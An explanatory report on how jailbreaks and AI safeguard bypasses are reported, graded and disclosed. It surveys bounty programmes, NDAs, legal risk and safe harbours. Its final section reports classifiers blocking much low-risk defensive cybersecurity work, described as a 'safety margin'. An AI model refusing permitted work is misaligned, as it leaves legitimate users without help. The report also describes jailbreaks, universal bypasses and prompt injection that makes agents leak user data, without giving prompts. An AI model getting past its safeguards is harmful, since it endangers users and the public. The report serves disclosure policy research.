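# How jailbreaks and safeguard bypasses in AI systems are disclosed

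## What a jailbreak is, and how software flaws came to be disclosed

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's measures to stop it from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. According to the survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), the word first meant bypassing the restrictions on a mobile device, especially Apple's iPhone. People outside the developers regularly find jailbreaks and have to decide whom to tell, how much to say, and when. People in software security worked out answers to those questions for software flaws over several decades, and proposals for disclosing jailbreaks mostly start from those answers.

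### Safeguards and the ways past them

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers can change the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests or trying to make it unlearn dangerous material. They can also add safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Limiting who may use a model and monitoring what people do with it are also safeguards.

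The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, pairs its language model OLMo with a classifier, WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test that showed the two were connected more loosely than intended. When WildGuard flagged something, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of taking the stricter approach of inserting a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. A jailbreak therefore gets past a whole system, and the weak point may be in how its parts are connected.

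Suppose a bookshop owner has trained a chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. When a customer asks directly who the murderer is, the chatbot politely refuses. Another customer finds an indirect way of asking, and the chatbot names the murderer. That indirect way of asking is a jailbreak. It is a narrow jailbreak if it unlocks only that one behaviour. If the same technique also gets the chatbot to reveal the staff's home addresses, the alarm code and whatever else the owner wanted to keep secret, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning that it works across a wide range of harmful requests.

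Universal jailbreaks worry researchers most because someone who has one doesn't need to find another for the next question. Narrow ones can still matter a great deal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

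Some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that Gleave heads, tested four leading models for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak in the test, while numerous universal jailbreaks worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A model that resists every jailbreak in one test may still be vulnerable to others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

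### How software security settled on a compromise

The argument over publishing weaknesses is older than computers. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* traces it to an 1853 treatise on locks, when locksmiths disagreed over whether to keep the defects of locks within the trade or make them public. People later took the same two positions on software flaws. Under secrecy, the finder tells only the vendor (the maker of the software), so no announcement alerts attackers. But attackers can find the flaw themselves, customers don't know to protect themselves, and a vendor under no pressure can delay the repair. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once. Customers learn of the danger and the vendor has to act, but attackers can read the same announcement and exploit the flaw before it is repaired.

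In November 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that used known vulnerabilities and weak passwords to spread itself through several thousand computers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded body at Carnegie Mellon University, was founded the same year, and O'Reilly's *CERT’s Current Process* describes this as a reaction to the outbreak. CERT/CC became the model for a coordinator, a third party that passes a report to every affected vendor and arranges the timing of publication.

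CERT/CC (2000) said that from October 2000 it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a fix. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair meant changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC would credit the finder and warn the vendor before publishing. It would not distribute exploits, meaning working attack code, because in its experience few people benefit from them compared with the number harmed by attackers who use them.

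CERT/CC would publish a flaw even without a fix because it had observed that people who found flaws and had no dependable route to publication often felt they had no choice but to go public themselves to force the vendor to act.

Since then, practice has differed over who sets the disclosure date. In CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, "responsible" disclosure means the finder announces a timeline and expects the vendor to keep to it, while in coordinated disclosure the two negotiate the timeline, sometimes through a third party. Ninety days became a customary period. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) call it standard in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* and give the example of researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT output parts of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after the 90 days had passed.

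The vendor got the time it wanted, a warning and a chance to give its side, but it could no longer suppress a report permanently. The finder, who wanted a repair and some recognition, had to wait. In return, the finder got a deadline the vendor could not ignore and, as Cattell and colleagues point out, evidence of good faith that helps to avoid legal conflict. Customers were exposed for some weeks to a danger they did not know about, on the understanding that they would eventually be told, preferably with a fix to install.

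Bug bounty programmes then began paying outsiders for reports of flaws that met the programmes' rules. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the companies that run these programmes for vendors as a new class of coordinator. Payment often comes with conditions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have documented the spread of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs, contracts that bar the signer from revealing stated information) in bounty programmes. These scholars think NDAs are eroding the older arrangement, in which researchers kept flaws secret only until a set date.

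That bargain is also under strain in software, so anyone applying it to jailbreaks is adopting a practice that is itself changing. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) shares an article by Melissa Hathaway, who argues that AI models now find exploitable vulnerabilities so quickly and in such numbers that they upset the balance between discovery and repair.

### Where a jailbreak differs from a software bug

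As early as 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* raised the questions of whether the norm of responsible disclosure would extend to AI at all and what the equivalent of "patching" would be.

In a typical software bug, a web page passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database, which obeys it as a command. A programmer fixes this by finding the line responsible and rewriting it so that the database treats typed text only as text. Jailbreaks often can't be traced to a single line of code. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET explain that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, which makes its vulnerabilities harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture and redefining what it is for as possible remedies. Prompt injection is a related problem, in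 which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. According to a summary by ADS, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that developers may never fully fix it, because language models cannot tell data from instructions. That warning may not apply to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold that a company can usually implement a fix once it knows of a jailbreak.

A jailbreak may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next because a language model's answers involve chance, whereas a software exploit generally either works or doesn't. *The Great Pretender* (2026) looks for chance at two points, when an attacker generates the jailbreak and when somebody evaluates it, and varies the size of the AI judge to see how much the choice of judge matters. Chance also affects what counts as a finding. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everybody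 expects to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a method for getting any email through is very useful. They also allow for cases where a single failure is unacceptable.

The harm a jailbreak does depends almost entirely on what the answer contains and how much it adds to what the user could already find elsewhere, whereas breaking into a database is wrong whatever the database holds. McGregor and colleagues, who had to judge such answers, found that harmfulness sometimes depended on the asker's state of mind, and that material illegal or taboo in one culture was ordinary in another. They also had to settle questions such as whether a given chemical formula described a dangerous substance, which a software security team doesn't normally know.

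One technique may also work on several developers' models, which is called transfer. A public record at 0DIN (2026), Mozilla's bounty programme for AI, lists a single jailbreak against 13 models from seven developers. 0DIN rates its severity as low, so a jailbreak that affects many models isn't necessarily serious. Transfer is inconsistent. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that it depends on how strong the jailbreak is against the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Software products can share flaws too, typically because they contain the same code, and a coordinator can then ask who uses that code, but models affected by the same jailbreak may have no shared component to look up.

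How a developer can fix a flaw also depends on where the model runs. A hosted model sits on the developer's own servers, so the developer can change it for every user at once. But Cattell and colleagues note that users cannot see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after a repair. Other developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, and they cannot recall those copies. They can publish a safer version, as a software vendor would, but people may not switch to it. The owner of a vulnerable computer is normally the victim and wants the update, whereas a person who wants harmful answers has reason to keep the old model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, adds that the original developer has no control over copies that other people have retrained.

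Most jailbreaks are not recorded in the public catalogues of software flaws. The main catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), has given flaws standard identifiers since 1999, so that people can tell when they are discussing the same one. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. One concerned an email security product whose model outsiders could copy, and the other a way of running code on a computer through a language model. Neither was a jailbreak in the sense used here. To meet the CVE definition, a flaw must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison has arguably leaked nobody's data, and it keeps running normally. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) considers what would happen if machine-learning flaws did get CVE identifiers,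 and suggests that the main gain might be a line of communication between the academics who study such flaws and the people who operate the systems.

### Reporting flaws as well as vulnerabilities

Because of differences like these, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that AI needs a process for disclosing *flaws*, which include security vulnerabilities but are not limited to them. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the purpose and limits the developer has set for the model. This covers jailbreaks, but also problems that may involve no attacker, such as a hiring model that turns out to be biased against a group nobody had tested.

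Cattell and colleagues would also measure each report against the developer's own documentation instead of one general definition of a vulnerability. This documentation would be an extended "model card" that sets out what the system is for and what its known limits are. If the developer claims in the card that a filter blocks hate speech, a reliable way round the filter is a flaw, but the same prompt would not reveal a flaw in a bare model whose card lists no protections. A finder would submit sample inputs together with the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer would check whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour contradicts the card. A finder who disagreed with a rejection could appeal to an independent panel, which matters because the developer is often the only party able to verify the problem. The system would keep the samples from accepted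 reports and rerun them later, since a problem that disappears in one version can return in the next.

An obvious weakness is that the developer sets the standard for what counts as a flaw, so a company that promises little will have few flaws. The proposal partly addresses this with a "common use" clause, which brings widespread uses of a model into scope even if the card never mentioned them.

A trial followed in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, with OLMo as the target. McGregor and colleagues report that 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Reviewers most often rejected reports for showing one instance of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic pattern. Partway through the first day, they introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. They then received so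 many single-prompt jailbreaks that by evening they had made them ineligible for the smaller award. One participant, encouraged by the small award and then frustrated when jailbreaks no longer qualified, went on to build systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350. The wider definition also proved useful. Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the institute changed the model card to rule out that use. The trial hardly tested independent judgement, because although volunteers helped participants argue their case, a panel from OLMo's own safety programme and its partners made the decisions.

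Later work kept the word "flaw" and many of the procedures. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025), Longpre and Appel called for a standard report form that states how often the bad output appears, and for a centre that would route reports to everyone affected. They also called for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith within stated rules. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a tool that can send one report to several recipients. They cite Cattell and colleagues for their definition of a flaw but broaden it to include behaviour that violates an "explicit or implicit policy", so behaviour can count as a flaw even when the developer's model card has little detail.

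The NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute stayed closer to ordinary vulnerability disclosure, considering how to adapt it to safeguard bypasses, their term for jailbreaks and similar attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists questions they left open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used, how to mitigate a weakness, and how to handle attacks that transfer.

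CERT/CC's *Why this guide* describes disclosure as a loop in which people who know of a vulnerability keep asking what to do about it and whom else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. For a jailbreak, these questions come up over five steps. The first is discovery, when a finder gets past a model's safeguards. The finder then reports the jailbreak to the developer, if the developer has a channel that accepts such reports. Next comes grading, when somebody checks that the technique works and decides how serious it is. The developer then tries to fix the problem. The last step is publication, which may be in full, in outline or not at all.

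## Where a finder can report a jailbreak, and on what terms

Where a finder can report a jailbreak depends on whose model it works on and what kind of harm it enables. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biological information, if the finder signs an NDA. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, but it doesn't pay for them or require an NDA. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes. Someone who looks for jailbreaks without a developer's permission may break the developer's terms of use, and possibly the law.

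### What each developer accepts

OpenAI at first didn't consider jailbreaks suitable for bounties. In 2023 it offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but asked finders to report model safety issues on a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

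In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against a safeguard it had not yet released. The following July, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first finder whose single prompt got a model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. That September, OpenAI (2025) offered the same amounts for jailbreaking GPT-5.

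Anthropic's programme now runs all year on HackerOne. Under the terms in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), people apply to join, and accepted applicants sign an NDA. They then receive a list of harmful biological questions and free access to Anthropic's latest model with its live classifiers, which they may use only for authorised testing. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and it alone decides on payment.

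OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April, offering $25,000 to the first finder whose single prompt, entered in an empty chat, got answers to all five biology questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme covering both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme stopped covering GPT-5.5 at the end of that month.

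Anthropic currently asks only about biological threats, and OpenAI, whose 2025 questions included chemistry, now asks only about biology. These terms are narrower than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest when they describe both companies' programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that works on every topic would presumably work on the biology questions too, but a finder whose technique works only for nerve agents has no obvious claim to either reward.

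After the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set up a separate HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of the model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak there without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

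Finders can report other jailbreaks of Anthropic's models by email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes these jailbreaks from the company's rules for security research but welcomes reports detailed enough for staff to reproduce them. In May 2026 Anthropic repeated the invitation, with a different address, in the rules of its public security bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the case a little for Anthropic when they write that a finder outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning weapons of mass destruction. But Anthropic offers no reward for these emailed reports, and it isn't clear that its promises to security researchers, such as a reply within three business days, apply to someone who sends one.

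In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened the public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse that may not count as a security vulnerability. A finder can report, for example, hidden text that makes a ChatGPT agent leak its user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. Quinn puts the top reward at $7,500. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but the wording leaves some doubt about how strictly. OpenAI's examples of what it won't accept are trivial, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find, and it may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have clear remedies. A finder could submit a serious jailbreak outside biology, but wouldn't know whether OpenAI would accept it. The requirement for a clear remedy resembles OpenAI's reasoning in 2023. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that the company wants to reward bug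 fixes and won't pay for "general product improvements".

Google says jailbreaks take long-term work to fix and prefers that finders report them through the tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and Google does not acknowledge reports made with it. Another is a form for unlawful content, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Both are for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to describe the method that produced it. Google's bounty does cover some attacks made through prompts. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of these attacks and accepts three, but sends reports about harmful content elsewhere.

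xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, asks finders to email model issues to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability may be part of the explanation, because a record showing that a company knew of a danger could help someone who later sued it. Legal scholars gave this warning in 2024. As a sign that developers do worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash. The motive is plausible, but an inbox that nobody reads would produce the same silence.

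| Channel | Who may report | What it accepts | Pay | NDA | Publishing | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology programme | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that answer its biology questions | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | No clear right |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
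| Anthropic, email | Anyone | Any jailbreak | None offered | None mentioned | No specific rule for jailbreaks | Anthropic encourages it for vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, biology programme | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that answer its biology questions | $50,000 | Yes | No | No clear right |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Agent hijacking, leaks and account abuse, but not jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 | – | – | – |
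| Google, Meta and xAI, bounty programmes | – | No jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks | – | – | – |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, looked at disclosure and bug bounties for its Summer 2026 index. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Google DeepMind got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic even though it is the only one of the three without a bounty for jailbreaks, so the grade evidently depends on much else.

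### How the rewards compare

OpenAI pays far more for the most serious flaws in its software than for a universal jailbreak. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional critical flaw can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The higher figure is nearly three and a half times the $50,000 OpenAI pays for a universal biology jailbreak and almost five times Anthropic's maximum. Other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT earn a base reward of up to $30,000, which is less than OpenAI pays for the jailbreak.

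Someone deciding how to spend the next month may care more about the rewards for lesser findings than about the largest ones. OpenAI also pays for medium and high-severity security flaws, and in November 2026 it raised the midpoints of the medium, high and critical reward ranges more than fourfold on average. It applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision, and it pays extra for well-documented reports and for loyalty. Someone looking for software flaws can therefore hope to earn something from minor finds, whereas in the biology programme a smaller award for partial success is at OpenAI's discretion.

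Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that, without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious finder may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic's cyber channel is legitimate and has generous terms, but it pays nothing, so it does little to reduce the incentive to sell.

Finders can also win money outside the developers' own programmes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports on a competition with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. It focuses on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The $300,000 is the total for the whole contest, so it isn't comparable with a reward for one jailbreak.

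### Channels beyond the developers

Incident databases, government agencies and security coordinators also have their own reporting forms. Before building their FLARE-AI tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belonged to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The rest included CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Mozilla's 0DIN and several public collections of AI incidents.

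Only three of the 12 reporting channels let a reporter stay anonymous: Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's form for reporting content offers none of the three.

Nine of the 12 forms surveyed allow publication, but the survey covered forms for every kind of AI flaw, so a channel that allows publication may not accept jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues list Anthropic's form, one of the nine, as a channel for vulnerabilities. It is separate from the biology programme, which has an NDA. Anthropic has since closed its older disclosure programme on HackerOne and sends reporters to the public security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks.

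The forms also differ in length. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Finders naturally prefer the short one, but developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know which version of a model it affects, whether the finder reached it through the website or another company's product, and even where the finder was, because laws differ by location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box, so a finder can complete every field and still omit what the developer needs.

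Many AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that these channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic, existed. Developers often add to the confusion by having two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues think this is partly why so many jailbreaks are posted on social media. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe, so they may have missed difficulties that finders face elsewhere.

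### The dispute over NDAs

Under Anthropic's NDA, participants in the biology programme may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. They also may not discuss the test questions, the classifiers, the models under test or the other participants. Anthropic may keep, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 contest covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither company mentions an end date for its confidentiality terms.

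The developers explain little about these terms. Anthropic says that its NDA protects the confidentiality of the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave oppose the present terms but acknowledge that attackers could use a jailbreak published before it is fixed. This is the main reason for secrecy, as it is in software.

Some details are worth keeping secret even after a jailbreak is fixed. If a list of test questions leaked, people would know what to ask, and Anthropic would have to write a new list. Details of how a classifier works could help an attacker avoid it, and a jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's. These are good reasons to withhold prompts, answers and technical details, but much weaker reasons to stop a finder from telling people, a year later, that a model had a universal jailbreak and that its developer took three weeks to fix it.

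Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the NDAs now protect the developers' reputations more than public safety. Policymakers and the public cannot learn how often finders break the safeguards or how quickly developers respond. An NDA may prevent a finder from warning a government. It may also prevent the finder from warning a second developer whose model has the same weakness, because the terms don't clearly allow it. The older practice in software security at least let a finder tell other affected parties privately before publishing.

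Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA for the "privilege" of telling an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. The finder signs before knowing whether the developer will accept the report. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, made a similar complaint about the GPT-5.5 contest, where participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One commenter interested in the subject thought signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Forum comments don't show how many capable finders stay away, and we need better evidence to know whether NDAs deter effort overall.

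Anthropic follows a different practice when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to share details publicly with defenders after 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, if no patch has come out sooner, unless it sees a compelling security reason to do otherwise. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because administrators who read about a software flaw can protect their own machines, whereas a user of a hosted chatbot can do almost nothing about a jailbreak. Still, the practice shows that the company accepts fixed deadlines in principle and expects other organisations to do the same.

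As a compromise, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let finders describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period has passed. NDAs should also let finders tell governments and report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects. With the bookshop chatbot, the finder could announce that a universal jailbreak had exposed private information, and that the owner heard about it in March and fixed it in April. The finder would withhold the prompt that worked, the addresses and the alarm code.

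This would deal with most of the objections, because the public could learn how well the safeguards held without receiving instructions for defeating them. But deciding what counts as general terms is difficult. Even naming a family of techniques could save a skilled attacker weeks of searching, so someone would have to judge each summary, and a developer worried about embarrassment isn't the ideal judge. The time limit raises a harder problem. A developer could keep a finder silent by never fixing the jailbreak if there were no limit, but with a limit the finder may end up announcing that a model still has a weakness, and attackers would then know that a search is likely to succeed.

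Anthropic's cyber channel already goes further than this proposal in one respect, because it requires no NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about biology because it has been under more outside pressure over cyberattacks, not because biology is more dangerous. Another possible explanation is that many cyberattack techniques are also everyday tools for defenders, who benefit from discussing them, while far fewer people have a legitimate use for instructions on making a pathogen. But this would justify stricter secrecy only about what the model said, which a finder can leave out when reporting that the jailbreak existed.

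### The legal risk of testing without permission

Participants in a private bounty get permission to attack the developer's model, as well as money, in exchange for signing an NDA. People who refuse the NDA, or whom the developer turns down, don't have that permission, and they can get into trouble for testing the model before they have anything to report.

Terms of use pose the most immediate risk to a finder. According to Stanford HAI, an AI research institute at Stanford University, leading companies' terms prohibit outside safety research, including jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security. A company can ban the tester or go to court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. They add that existing legal protections may not apply, because developers often exclude jailbreaks from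 their security programmes.

In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre says that testers have lost access to their accounts at many companies. These bans also stop testers from checking whether a fix works, at least from their own accounts. Some testers also fear that testing a company will hurt their chances of getting a job there. Developers give selected researchers access through special programmes, but Longpre thinks this produces an unrepresentative group because the companies choose who tests them.

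Computer-misuse laws, which generally punish accessing a computer without authorisation, are a less certain danger. HackerOne considers many of them outdated and so broad that even researchers acting in good faith could be liable. Someone who types a prompt into a chatbot from their own account hasn't broken into a computer in the ordinary sense, so a company that wanted to use such a law against them would probably have to argue that breaking the terms of use ended their authorisation.

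Jailbreaking an AI system may carry a legal risk under section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. HackerOne lists recommendations to exempt AI research from this section, and an appeal by the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee to the US Copyright Office to extend its exemption for security research to AI safety. These requests show that people take the risk seriously, but not that a court would apply the section to a jailbreak.

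The law is much stricter about child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues treat this as a case of strict liability, meaning a person can commit the offence without intending any harm. Image and video models are especially prone to producing such material. Developers normally want proof, but possessing this material or submitting it as evidence may be illegal. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on the problem, though Google directs people to a separate process for reporting illegal content. The first step in FLARE-AI includes a question about such material, and the system refers the person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

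### What safe harbours cover

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. According to a memo from the Federation of American Scientists almost a year later, few of them had kept the promise. By then, Longpre and others had proposed a safe harbour for AI evaluation, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one. The safe harbour would be voluntary for companies and was meant to ease testers' fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action.

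Ordinary security safe harbours don't clearly protect people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in good faith under its policy. But its 2025 policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" a few lines above the invitation to email jailbreaks. The May 2026 bounty rules also put jailbreaks out of scope and then ask for them by email. Anthropic may not want to sue someone who responds to its invitation, but that person has no clear written promise to rely on. The promise also covers only legal action, not whether the person can keep their account.

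In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt for their AI systems. It covers people who probe a model's behaviour or try to bypass its safeguards, including by jailbreaking. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the text builds on the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research. HackerOne had earlier pressed the department to explain how that policy would apply to AI.

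HackerOne also recommends that a safe harbour apply by default, including to research done before the finder reports anything. It says the company shouldn't decide on its own whether somebody acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. Anthropic's promise is weaker on who judges good faith, since it applies only to people who have acted in good faith "in our sole determination".

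HackerOne has a commercial interest in companies inviting more testing. New programmes on its platform automatically get the older safe harbour for conventional security research, but each company has to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change which reports the programme accepts, so a developer could promise not to sue people who jailbreak its model and still refuse to pay for, or even read, their reports.

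The protection also covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If someone finds a jailbreak of Claude while using Cursor, another company's programming tool that includes Claude, a promise from Anthropic wouldn't stop Cursor's owner from objecting to what the finder did inside its product. Neither company could waive a criminal law on the finder's behalf.

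## How a reported jailbreak is checked and graded

When a developer receives a report, somebody has to repeat the jailbreak, judge whether the model's answers are dangerous, and decide how urgent the problem is. Security teams call this triage. They have had a common score for the severity of software flaws for nearly twenty years, but AI developers have mostly graded jailbreaks by their own criteria, which they often don't publish. In June 2026, a disagreement over the severity of one jailbreak led to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 being offline for nearly three weeks.

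### Repeating the result

Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a report should include a detailed description of the flaw and either clear steps to reproduce it or a working demonstration. Anthropic's bounty program for ordinary security flaws pays nothing for a report that the company's staff can't reproduce from the details given.

Whether a jailbreak works depends partly on chance, so the person checking a report may follow every step and still get a refusal. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty deals with this by requiring that an attack to hijack an agent work at least half the time. A few attempts aren't enough to check this. If an attack works exactly half the time, someone who tries it three times has a one in eight chance of seeing only failures, and may dismiss a valid report. Even in ten attempts, the attack has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, compared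 with about 5% for an attack that works 70% of the time. A finder whose technique is close to the threshold should therefore record every attempt, including the failures.

A jailbreak that usually fails can still be dangerous, because the attacker can try again. If it works one time in ten, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, unless the developer notices the failures and closes the account. The attacker also has to recognise a correct answer. An attacker can test code by running it, but a novice with several sets of laboratory instructions may have no way of telling which is right.

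The number of different requests a technique works on is distinct from how often one prompt works, and developers and testers set different thresholds for it. Anthropic is most concerned about techniques that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for the majority of questions in a domain. For its leaderboard, FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). OpenAI's biology contest required answers to all five questions for the full reward. A technique that worked on 60% of questions could be among Anthropic's most serious cases but miss FAR.AI's threshold and not earn OpenAI's full reward. The question sets differ in difficulty, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable.

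### Judging whether the answer is dangerous

A model that stops refusing may still give a useless answer. A grader has to judge whether the answer is correct, detailed enough to act on, and something the user could have found elsewhere. In biology and chemistry, the grader has to be a specialist, who can't safely test a dangerous recipe by following it.

Outside evaluators have tried to make these judgements more consistent. Scale AI's *Fortress* contains more than 1,010 prompts that experts wrote to test safeguards, covering weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt has its own marking guide, which a panel of AI judges applies to the model's answer. Scale AI also pairs each prompt with a harmless one and scores the model separately for risky answers and needless refusals, so a developer can't get a good result simply by making the model refuse everything. But a marking guide is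 much easier to write for a known prompt than for a jailbreak that hasn't been reported yet.

In cybersecurity, the same answer can help an attacker or a defender. In July 2026 Anthropic published lists of what Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block: prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk "dual use" work, such as developing exploits, which professional testers also do. Low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, is mostly defensive, but the classifiers still block a large fraction of it. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin, because a rule that blocks some harmless requests is less likely to let a harmful one through.

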